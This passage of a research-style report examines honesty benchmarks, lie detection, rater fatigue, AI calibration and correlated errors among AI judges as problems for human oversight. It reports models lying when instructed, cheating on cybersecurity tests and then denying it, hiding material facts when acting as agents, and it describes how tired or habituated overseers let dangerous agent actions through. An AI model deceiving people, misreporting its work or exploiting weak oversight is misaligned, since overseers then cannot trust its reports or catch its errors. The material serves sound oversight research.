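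In 2025, Ren and colleagues reported lying rates for ten leading models, ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but not more honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a later study that used the method of MASK, Ren and colleagues' benchmark, and found that models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in honesty.

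A model can also become more honest without learning new facts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B's MASK honesty score rose from 54% to 81% when its internal activity was steered towards honesty as it wrote.

Some newer models lie much less on this test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, gives a MASK honesty rate of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower honesty rate than for any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. On a test of factual knowledge, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Mythos 5 and above every other Claude model. When a system prompt asked it to assert, for example, that the moon landing was faked, it noted in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but complied because it judged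 the response to be "low-harm". The model can therefore be both competent and dishonest, at least when someone instructs it to lie. In Anthropic's separate audit of its conduct, it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

Honesty scores from different reports may not be comparable, because reports can treat evasive answers differently. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of around 45% for most of the models it compares and 88% for gpt-oss-120b. Its score is the share of responses that are openly honest, whereas Anthropic's is the share that don't contradict the model's belief. A model that dodged every question would get 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second. In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a member of the team defended the more lenient count, arguing that a model that always evades tells no lies.

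MASK also does not measure deception by silence. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested 20 models on 159 scenarios based on American court cases, each with an opportunity to misstate or hide an important fact. The models hid facts more often than they misstated them. Without added pressure, they acted fraudulently in 3% of cases when advising a user, 15% when drafting a message for the user to send and 21% when acting on the user's behalf. A model's record as an advisor may therefore be weak evidence of its honesty as an agent.

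Models can also mislead people about their own conduct. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### The objection that belief is inferred

Nobody observes B directly. MASK infers it from what the model says without pressure and assumes that the belief stays the same under pressure. One type of example has no neutral question. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that in these examples the prompt supplies the facts, and the test assumes the model believes them.

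Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that these inferences can go wrong. In one MASK example, the model plays a guard who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction, and a false line in a piece of fiction is not a lie. Prompts may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. They take this as a sign that its belief about itself had changed, in which case it was being honest when it called itself Qwen.

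Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been true, and its replies matched MASK's labels 84% of the time. This supports the claim that the model could recognise its statements as false. It is weaker evidence that the model intended to deceive, because an actor would also admit after the play that the lines were untrue.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona says consistently across five samples, with no incentive to lie. The paper discards questions that the assistant gets wrong, so it tests honesty only where the model is competent.

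In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) look for beliefs that also affect a model's behavior on other tasks. They trained one model to treat the user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate into French a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery, the model used feminine word endings, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. In both cases, its written reasoning stated that the user was female. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such beliefs in most earlier models that researchers had trained to lie. Those models may simply have learned to produce false sentences.

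Cooney and colleagues then tested lie detectors on 13 models with verified beliefs. Detectors that don't read the model's reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 81–85% when a prompt told ordinary models to lie, but only 50–65% on the models trained to lie (chance is 50%). A detector that read the reasoning reached 82%, partly because they had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge that this is circular. To confirm that a model is lying, somebody must already have detected the lie in some setting, so a test set can't include lies that nobody can detect.

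Another approach makes no claim about beliefs. *JANUS* (2026) gives a model the same evidence twice, once with a neutral request and once with an institution's goal to serve, and compares how the model presents it. MASK's results can also be read this way, as a measure of how often a model's answer under pressure contradicts its answer to a neutral question. That rate is useful to a decision-maker who has weighted an advisor by its answers to routine questions and now has to ask an important one. The measure misses an advisor that gives the same false answer without pressure, which MASK would score as honest but inaccurate.

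## Which fault model fits tired human raters

Most people who rate AI responses for a living have no motive to lie about which one is better, but their competence may not last until the end of a shift. If raters' errors are noise, as is usually assumed, fatigue only adds more noise, and a developer can average it out by buying more ratings. Wu notes that standard practice is to go further and treat ratings from different people and settings as interchangeable, so that one rating per pair is enough.

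Fatigue could lead raters to skip items or fall back on a default, such as "approve", the left-hand response or whatever the machine suggested. If fatigue only added noise, their mistakes would favour no particular answer.

### A million mammograms

The largest test comes from breast cancer screening in England, where two specialists examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 specialists who read the images of more than a million women. At the start of a session, the specialists recalled 4.66% of women. By the 200th case without a break of at least 20 minutes, they were recalling 3.24%.

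Reversing one decision in 100 at random would raise the recall rate from 4.66% to about 5.6%. Fewer than 1% of the women had a cancer that screening found, so nearly every reversal would turn a "normal" into a recall. But the specialists chose "normal" more often as they worked through a batch. Easier cases at the end of a batch can't explain this, because in one arm of the trial the two specialists read each batch in opposite orders and both showed the same trend.

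Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant change in the share of cancers detected, and concluded that accuracy improved because there were fewer false alarms. Their results could still include some harm, since they estimate that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by about 4% over 100 cases, with a margin of error from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. They also summarise a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which detected cancers fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. I think the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because both fit a reader who demands stronger evidence before recalling someone as the session goes on. That change is systematic because it affects borderline cases but not obvious ones.

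Older research found much faster declines, with wartime radar operators missing more targets after 30 to 45 minutes. Those operators had to spot signals before they disappeared, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants. Rating text at one's own pace is more like reading mammograms.

### Annotators and moderators

In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) analysed about a million answers from 94 professional annotators, who spent about a second on each question about what a street photograph showed. On the fitted curve, the odds of an annotator disagreeing with the majority fell by nearly 40% over the first hour and a half of continuous work, returned to their starting level after a little over three hours, and then kept rising.

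That looks like a warm-up followed by growing scatter, but "can't solve" answers also counted as departures. They made up roughly 30% of departures here and nearly 90% in a second, smaller dataset, so much of the apparent noise is omission. In the second dataset, time on task had no significant effect once Liao and colleagues allowed for differences between workers and between images. Even in the first, time on task was a much weaker predictor of departures than the worker or the image.

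Long projects can also wear people down over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, most consistently for two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. The evidence is modest, since the same mix of labels in random order would give runs of about 1.6.

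The best predictor of agreement was how close in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Later batches had longer gaps, so the effect of the gaps is hard to separate from that of tiredness. Students who label the same tweet within a minute may also be sitting together.

For content moderation, I found interviews but no measured error rates. The University of Queensland (2025) reports that moderators in India typically had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 19 seconds each, and commonly chose whichever decision was quickest. If the quickest decision is usually to leave a post up, their errors will mostly be harmful posts that stay online.

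### Judges and nurses

The best-known study of tired decision-makers reported that judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) review the dispute over this study in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. Critics mainly argued that the study overestimated the effect. An unpublished replication found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges have had mixed results.

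Andersson and colleagues then ran a stricter test, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before they had the data. They studied Swedish nurses on a medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care. In the early afternoon, nurses who had worked for 6.5 hours on average took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just started. If fatigue pushes people towards defaults, the tired nurses should have been more likely to give their own most common rating for the caller's type of complaint. The tired nurses' odds of doing so were 1.07 times the fresh nurses' odds, with a margin of error from 0.94 to 1.20. Across four such tests, the data were at least 22 times more probable if fatigue had no effect.

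This study is good evidence against a large shift towards defaults in skilled work with breaks and varied cases. It had no correct ratings to compare with, so it does not show that tired nurses were as accurate as fresh ones. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers around 8 a.m. and 19.3% around 6 p.m., probably because the callers differed, but the increase could easily be mistaken for an effect of fatigue.

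### When the default is to approve

People who supervise AI agents drift towards approval, though the clearest evidence is about experience rather than tiredness. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code changes written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The changes had not become smaller, the calendar date explained little of the rise, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Some reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agent was reliable. Telling that apart from carelessness would require checking how many bad changes they approved.

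Interviews and surveys suggest that some oversight failures come from carelessness. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Other users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 80 of 290 incident reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. This omission by the overseer is dangerous because unreviewed actions go ahead. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

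### Choices that people don't recognise as their own

Modeling rater error as random noise around a stable preference assumes that raters have a stable preference, and Wu's study of March 2026 gives reason to doubt that they do. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, participants saw the response they had picked on a new page and had to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead. People objected to only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant chose an answer explaining that the "morning star" is Venus, then praised the swapped-in answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

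Raters didn't object to the other 91% of swaps, which shows that asking raters to justify their choices is a poor way to catch wrong labels. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because the swap came after the click and the page no longer displayed the other response for comparison.

AI raters don't get tired, but they have related weaknesses. Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some of the low rates depended on the models being able to reread their own reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had given only its choice, without reasoning. Open pressure worked far better than misinformation. When Wu told the models that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, they gave way a median of 91% of the time.

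Wu also measured how many swapped labels a reward model can withstand. In a small model, randomly swapping 16% of labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. Halving the gap in a larger model took 33%. The usual accuracy test barely detects this damage, and swapping 10% of labels lowered the small model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Tired raters do more harm than the same number of random swaps would, because they are most likely to mislabel close calls, where swaps do the most harm.

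### What 63% agreement means

It is tempting to compare those thresholds with how often raters disagree. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences published by Anthropic, researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of pairs. That figure fits very different amounts of error:

- If the researchers are always right, the annotators are wrong 37% of the time.
- If both are right equally often and make independent random errors, each is wrong about 24% of the time, because 0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63.
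- If nobody makes errors, but tastes divide evenly on 74% of pairs, people agree on the other 26% and on half of the 74%, which again gives 63%.

Some disagreement is clearly about meaning or taste. In the Setswana tweets, most of it was over whether indirect political comments were negative or neutral, and Abdulmumin and colleagues regard that ambiguity as a real feature of the language. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because raters who share a bias will agree. None of these error rates can be compared with Wu's thresholds, which count only the swaps added on top of any errors already in the labels.

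### Leaning towards the machine's answer

Overseers of AI often see the machine's answer before they judge it. In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either could alone, which seemed to show that people could judge its answers well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). On questions of factual knowledge, people did best when they didn't converse with the model at all, and each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. Harder questions probably prompt longer conversations, so this doesn't show that conversing did harm. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that people in the original experiment succeeded simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copying the model.

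Suppose someone knows the answer to 30% of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Alone, the person gets 65% right. If they copy the model whenever they don't know, they get 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%, which is better than either the person or the model alone. But they catch none of the model's errors on the questions they couldn't answer themselves, which are the ones that matter for oversight as questions get harder.

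Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people chatted with a model that was right 75% of the time on its own. Those without further help were right 69% of the time, and those who also read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They stated their confidence, saw an answer from GPT-4 that they knew to be right "most of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received research suggestions written by GPT-4.

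The groups got 73% and 74% right, while copying GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%. After doing their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many had treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. The research still had some value, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. The participants were not experts, and Recchia and colleagues say their results may not carry over to stronger methods such as debate between AI systems.

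These people had weeks to finish and were not noticeably overworked, so rest alone won't remove this bias. They make errors on the same cases as the machine, where an overseer most needs to be accurate.

### A mixed model

No single fault class covers all this. A better description is that, at a given point in a session, a rater does one of four things with each item:

- skips it (an omission)
- gives the default answer without judging it
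- answers at random
- judges it, and is right unless a bias misleads them (a systematic error)

The share of each kind of answer changes as the session goes on. If a reviewer's default is to approve, and they fall back on it at random moments, every dangerous action has the same chance of slipping through, so the errors are random but skewed toward approval. If the default is to accept the machine's suggestion, the errors are systematic. In either case, lapses that cluster late in a session are not independent.

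In an invented example, a person reviews AI agents' actions, and one action in 20 is dangerous. Any action the reviewer skips goes ahead, and the reviewer judges the rest correctly.

| | Start of session | End of session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skips | 1% | 5% |
| Approves without looking | 5% | 30% |
| Answers at random | 2% | 4% |
| Dangerous actions that go ahead | 7% | 37% |
| Safe actions blocked | 1% | 2% |
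| All actions handled wrongly | 1.3% | 3.8% |

Someone who saw only the last row and assumed symmetric noise would expect about 4% of dangerous actions to get through at the end of the session, but the true figure is 37%.

A second reviewer helps less if both tire at the same time. Suppose half the actions have the rates in the first column and half those in the second, and the reviewers' lapses are otherwise independent. If both reviewers work in the same order, about 7% of dangerous actions get past both of them. If one works in reverse order, 2.6% do. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for the English mammography trial, gives this reasoning for reversing the order. Doing so made no difference in the trial, which fits with readers losing little of their ability to detect cancer during a session.

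### Telling the parts apart

Skipped items can be counted directly. The other parts leave different traces:

| Check | Random answers | Default answers | Bias tied to content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat an early item late in the session | Answers change in both directions | Answers move towards the default | Answers stay the same |
| Swap the positions of two responses | Clicks favour neither side | Clicks stay on one side, if the default is a side | Clicks follow the same response |
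| Plant items with known answers | Errors on good and bad items alike | Errors only where the default is wrong | Errors only where the misleading feature appears |
| Hide or change the machine's suggestion | No effect | Answers follow the suggestion, if that is the default | No effect |

Some of these checks can estimate how often a rater answers by default. If the software shuffles positions and a rater clicks the left-hand response 60% of the time, about 20% of the clicks are defaults to the left and the other 80% split evenly between left and right. On known-answer items, the reviewer in the example would wrongly approve 32% of bad items at the end of the session and wrongly block 2% of good ones. Random answers account for 2 percentage points of each error rate, so the other 30 points of wrong approvals are defaults.

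The most direct way to test whether a rater's preferences are stable is to show them the same item more than once. *Temporal and second language influence on intra-annotator agreement and stability* did this for hate speech and found that annotators agreed with their own earlier labels significantly less than annotation projects assume. But repeating items can't detect a bias that stays constant, including one caused by the form itself. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes a study in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it came after a question about offensive language. Researchers can detect this effect only by changing the order of the questions.

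Timing is weaker evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates hold steady. That pattern justifies a closer look, but the mammogram readers sped up by 25% over 200 cases without a clear loss of detection.

Known-answer items are the most informative check, but they are the hardest to make because someone has to be sure of the answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides solutions, marked by experts as correct or flawed, to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science and programming. It also records where the error is in many of the flawed solutions, so a tester can see whether a rater rejected a solution for the right reason.

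Planting bad items can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that nearly all the work a human auditor sees may be fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a theory that people search less and become more willing to say "normal" when targets are rare. If one item in ten has a planted flaw but only one in a thousand has a real one, the test will probably make raters look more vigilant than they usually are.

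## Which fault model fits miscalibrated AI models

Planting test items is a slow way to find out where an advisor goes wrong. A faster option with an AI model is to ask it how sure it is of each answer, as a percentage. If the percentages were reliable, the decision-maker would know which answers to check.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A model that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right is miscalibrated, because it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. That is model A in this invented comparison:

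| Model | Stated confidence | Right out of 100 | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% every time | 70 | 0.25 |
| B | 70% every time | 70 | 0.21 |
| C | 40% every time | 40 | 0.24 |
| D | 90% on 50 answers, 50% on the other 50 | 45 + 25 = 70 | 0.17 |

A and B are equally accurate, but only B is calibrated. C is calibrated too, although it is usually wrong.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model does best on average by stating its actual confidence. The score also improves when a model states lower confidence on the answers it is more likely to get wrong, so D beats B. Expected calibration error is a purer measure of calibration. It groups answers into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. This error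 is 20 points for A and zero for the other three.

A miscalibrated model is dishonest only if it says 90% while expecting 70%. In language models, dishonesty and miscalibration are hard to tell apart. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but that their stated confidence follows a separate and almost unrelated pattern. That can look like dishonesty, but researchers can read internal signals that the model may not use when it answers, so poor self-report is the more modest explanation.

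### What overconfidence disables

Suppose an agent refers a question to a person whenever its confidence is below 80%. Models A and D are equally accurate, but Model A never refers a question under this rule, so all 30 of its wrong answers go through. Model D refers about 50 questions, and only 5 of its wrong answers go through.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, list other decisions that depend on confidence in this way, such as passing a hard question to a stronger model or declining to answer. Overconfidence switches all of these safeguards off at once, and nothing alerts the decision-maker. The mentor rule of Plaut and colleagues avoids the problem, because their agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar, whatever its confidence.

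Discounting weak advice also fails when an advisor is overconfident. Under the log-odds weights for independent advisors, model A should get a weight of 0.85 because it is right 70% of the time, but it gets 2.20 because its stated accuracy is 90%. That is enough to outvote two calibrated 70% advisors who both disagree with it, so the group is right only when model A is, 70% of the time. A simple majority of the three would be right 78% of the time.

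Some overconfidence can be corrected. If a model always overstates its confidence by the same amount, the decision-maker can subtract that amount, as with any known systematic error. This works only if higher confidence still means a better chance of being right. Model A reports 90% confidence in every answer, so lowering its numbers turns it into B, whose confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check.

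### Calibration of models from 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. Guessing at random and saying 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, which nearly always stated either about 25% or something between 80% and 100%. Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question.

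The same two leading models are badly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. According to February 2026 figures on the *Humanity's Last Exam* page of Kris Yotam's wiki, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 46% right with a calibration error of 50%, and Opus 4.6 got 34% right with a calibration error of 46%. Kimi K2.5 had a larger calibration error of 67%.

Part of the difference comes from how people chose the questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) included only questions that had stumped several leading models. Similar models will be confident but wrong on many of these questions, so the exam makes models look more overconfident than a random sample of hard questions would. Mistakes in the answer key also make models look more overconfident, and one investigation estimated that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers were wrong. A model's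 calibration varies with the kind of question, so a decision-maker needs to measure it on the kind that will come up.

A test on open mathematical problems has no such answer key. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state the chance for each. After they removed problems that others had already solved or that had no clear true-or-false answer, 87 remained:

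| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine open conjectures, but its stated chances of success implied that it would solve about 54. Khaitan and colleagues found that it often mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a proof. Its stated chances were still useful for ranking problems, since a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model also chose the problems itself, and a list of problems that look solvable to it will favour ones whose difficulty it has underestimated. This selection explains some of the overconfidence, but probably not the full 51 percentage points.

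Models also guess when they could decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and scored 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of questions and declined to answer at most 10%.

### Splitting errors by running the model again

Confidence is one thing a model reports badly. The answers themselves can be wrong in ways that recur or in ways that don't, and the obvious test is to ask the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this and split the errors with a formula from statistics:

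error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrong in a fraction q of runs. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, its average score is 1 − q. This is q below the target of 1, so bias² is q². The variance is q(1 − q). The two add up to q, so the variance share, which is the variance divided by this total, is 1 − q. A model that errs in 3 runs out of 30 has a variance share of 90% on that question, and one that errs in all 30 has a share of zero.

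If a model errs 20% of the time, variance accounts for 80% of its error when it errs equally often on every question, and for none of its error when it always errs on the same fifth of the questions.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairing real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. In nearly every experiment, they took at least 30 samples per question, each with a new random seed. For the software tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed.

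The variance share rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took. Difficulty might explain this, because harder questions get longer reasoning. But when the samples for each question were split at the median length, the longer half still had a clearly higher variance share, although both halves were about equally accurate.

As Qwen3 models grew, the variance share fell on easy questions. It held steady or rose on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors in every group of questions.

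When o4-mini's answers were averaged, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, up to 32, but the bias did not change. An agent acting in the world mostly can't use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

### Objections to the split

In a blog summary, Hägele and colleagues wrote that failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment" as tasks get harder. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, disputes that this conclusion follows from the measurements.

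The measure is a ratio, so a model that almost never errs can score near 100% if its few errors are inconsistent, while a broken program that always prints the same answer scores zero. Neither score measures how well the model could pursue a goal. The post also argues that the results on size are mixed at best. In another model family, Gemma 3, the variance share fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The post also objects that the paper rules out by assumption schemers, which would hide their aims and err on purpose.

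One of the researchers replied that some of the writing did overstate the implications, and that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency of errors across samples. The revised paper says "error-incoherence" instead.

Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge a further limit, which is that bias exists only relative to a chosen target. If a chatbot always gives the flattering answer, its errors are all bias when the target is the truth, but it makes no errors when the target is what the user wants to hear. In the multiple-choice tests, the target is the correct answer, so bias means repeating a wrong answer, which may come from a common misconception and needn't reflect any goal. For the open-ended safety questions, they had no target and reported only variance.

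Given those limits, the paper is good evidence that a large part of a reasoning model's error on hard questions varies across repeated runs, but it is much weaker evidence about what a superhuman system would want. The models date from 2025, so the effect sizes may have changed.

### Errors that come back every time

A decision-maker should worry about the remaining part, the errors a model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer, possibly in other words, in its default reply and in all 15 further samples. On science and trivia questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than small ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Scale therefore removes inconsistent errors first and leaves mostly self-consistent ones, which fits the falling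 variance share on easy questions.

Methods that look for disagreement between samples can't detect self-consistent errors, which a model repeats across samples. Tan and colleagues tested one such method on four models. It scored 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected by asking models each question 50 times. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples for 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time when it reasoned step by step and 39% when it did not. An exploratory check on three newer Claude models found the same overconfidence in the strongest, Opus 4.7.

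### Errors that models share

A second model might catch errors that the first one keeps making. Tan and colleagues found some support for this, as Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But this is a strict test of shared error, since the second model has to give the same wrong answer every time to a question that allows many wrong answers.

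Looser tests find a lot of overlap in models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different designs and came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

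Studies from 2026 repeat the result on newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right about 92% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Here it gives 3 / 2.12, or 1.41. Three independent judges of that accuracy would produce a correct majority 98% of the time, but these three managed 93.3%. Five small open-weight models were much less accurate, at 66%, and counted as 2.77 judges.

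Wrong reference answers could account for some of this, because three accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and the correlation barely changed. But their judges were open-weight models that were already wrong more than a third of the time, so this is weaker evidence about judges that are nearly always right.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as correct. The panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. It was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

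AI models also make correlated errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1–0.3 for people in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises everyone makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

### Polling one model, polling many

These findings are compatible if AI models make more than one kind of error. A model's error on a question has a part that changes from run to run, a part that the model repeats but other models don't, and a part that other models repeat too. The first part is random, though its rate depends on the question. The other two are systematic, and the third also violates the assumption of independent errors that any vote among models relies on.

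*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates, and separated each model's average error on a question from the variation between its runs. With that average subtracted, the errors from two runs of the same model had a correlation of about zero. The average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Suspected mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation between models.

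Suppose that 40% of a single answer's squared error is run-to-run scatter, 20% is the model's own repeated error and 40% is common to all models. The first figure is invented, but the ratio between the other two gives a correlation of 0.67 between models. Averaging estimates then has these effects:

| Who answers | Squared error left |
| --- | --- |
| One model, once | 100% |
| One model, 20 times | 40 + 20 + 2 = 62% |
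| 20 models, once each | 40 + 1 + 2 = 43% |
| 20 models, 20 times each | 40 + 1 + 0.1 ≈ 41% |

Sampling one model repeatedly is therefore worth doing on hard questions that need long reasoning, where its answers vary widely. Disagreement among the samples is a useful warning. Agreement shows only that the model answers consistently, so a system that treats agreement as evidence of correctness will trust the errors the model repeats.

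Polling many models removes more, provided that the others are about as good as the first, but the gains soon level off. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, ran 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, and all 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). No method that picks one of the models' answers can therefore exceed 94.8% accuracy on that set. Pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on only about 2% of problems, so a low pairwise correlation is not enough to show that a large panel is safe.

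Choosing models from different companies helps less than one would expect. For two models that accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, with correlation ρ between those errors, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both error rates are 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both err from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues saw the same drop in correlation in one of their two comparisons when they paired models from different families instead of the same family. Shared false acceptances fell by only about one percentage point in that comparison and rose slightly in the other.

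Mixing strong and weak models is another option. Adding the five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised Hossain and colleagues' effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three best judges alone.

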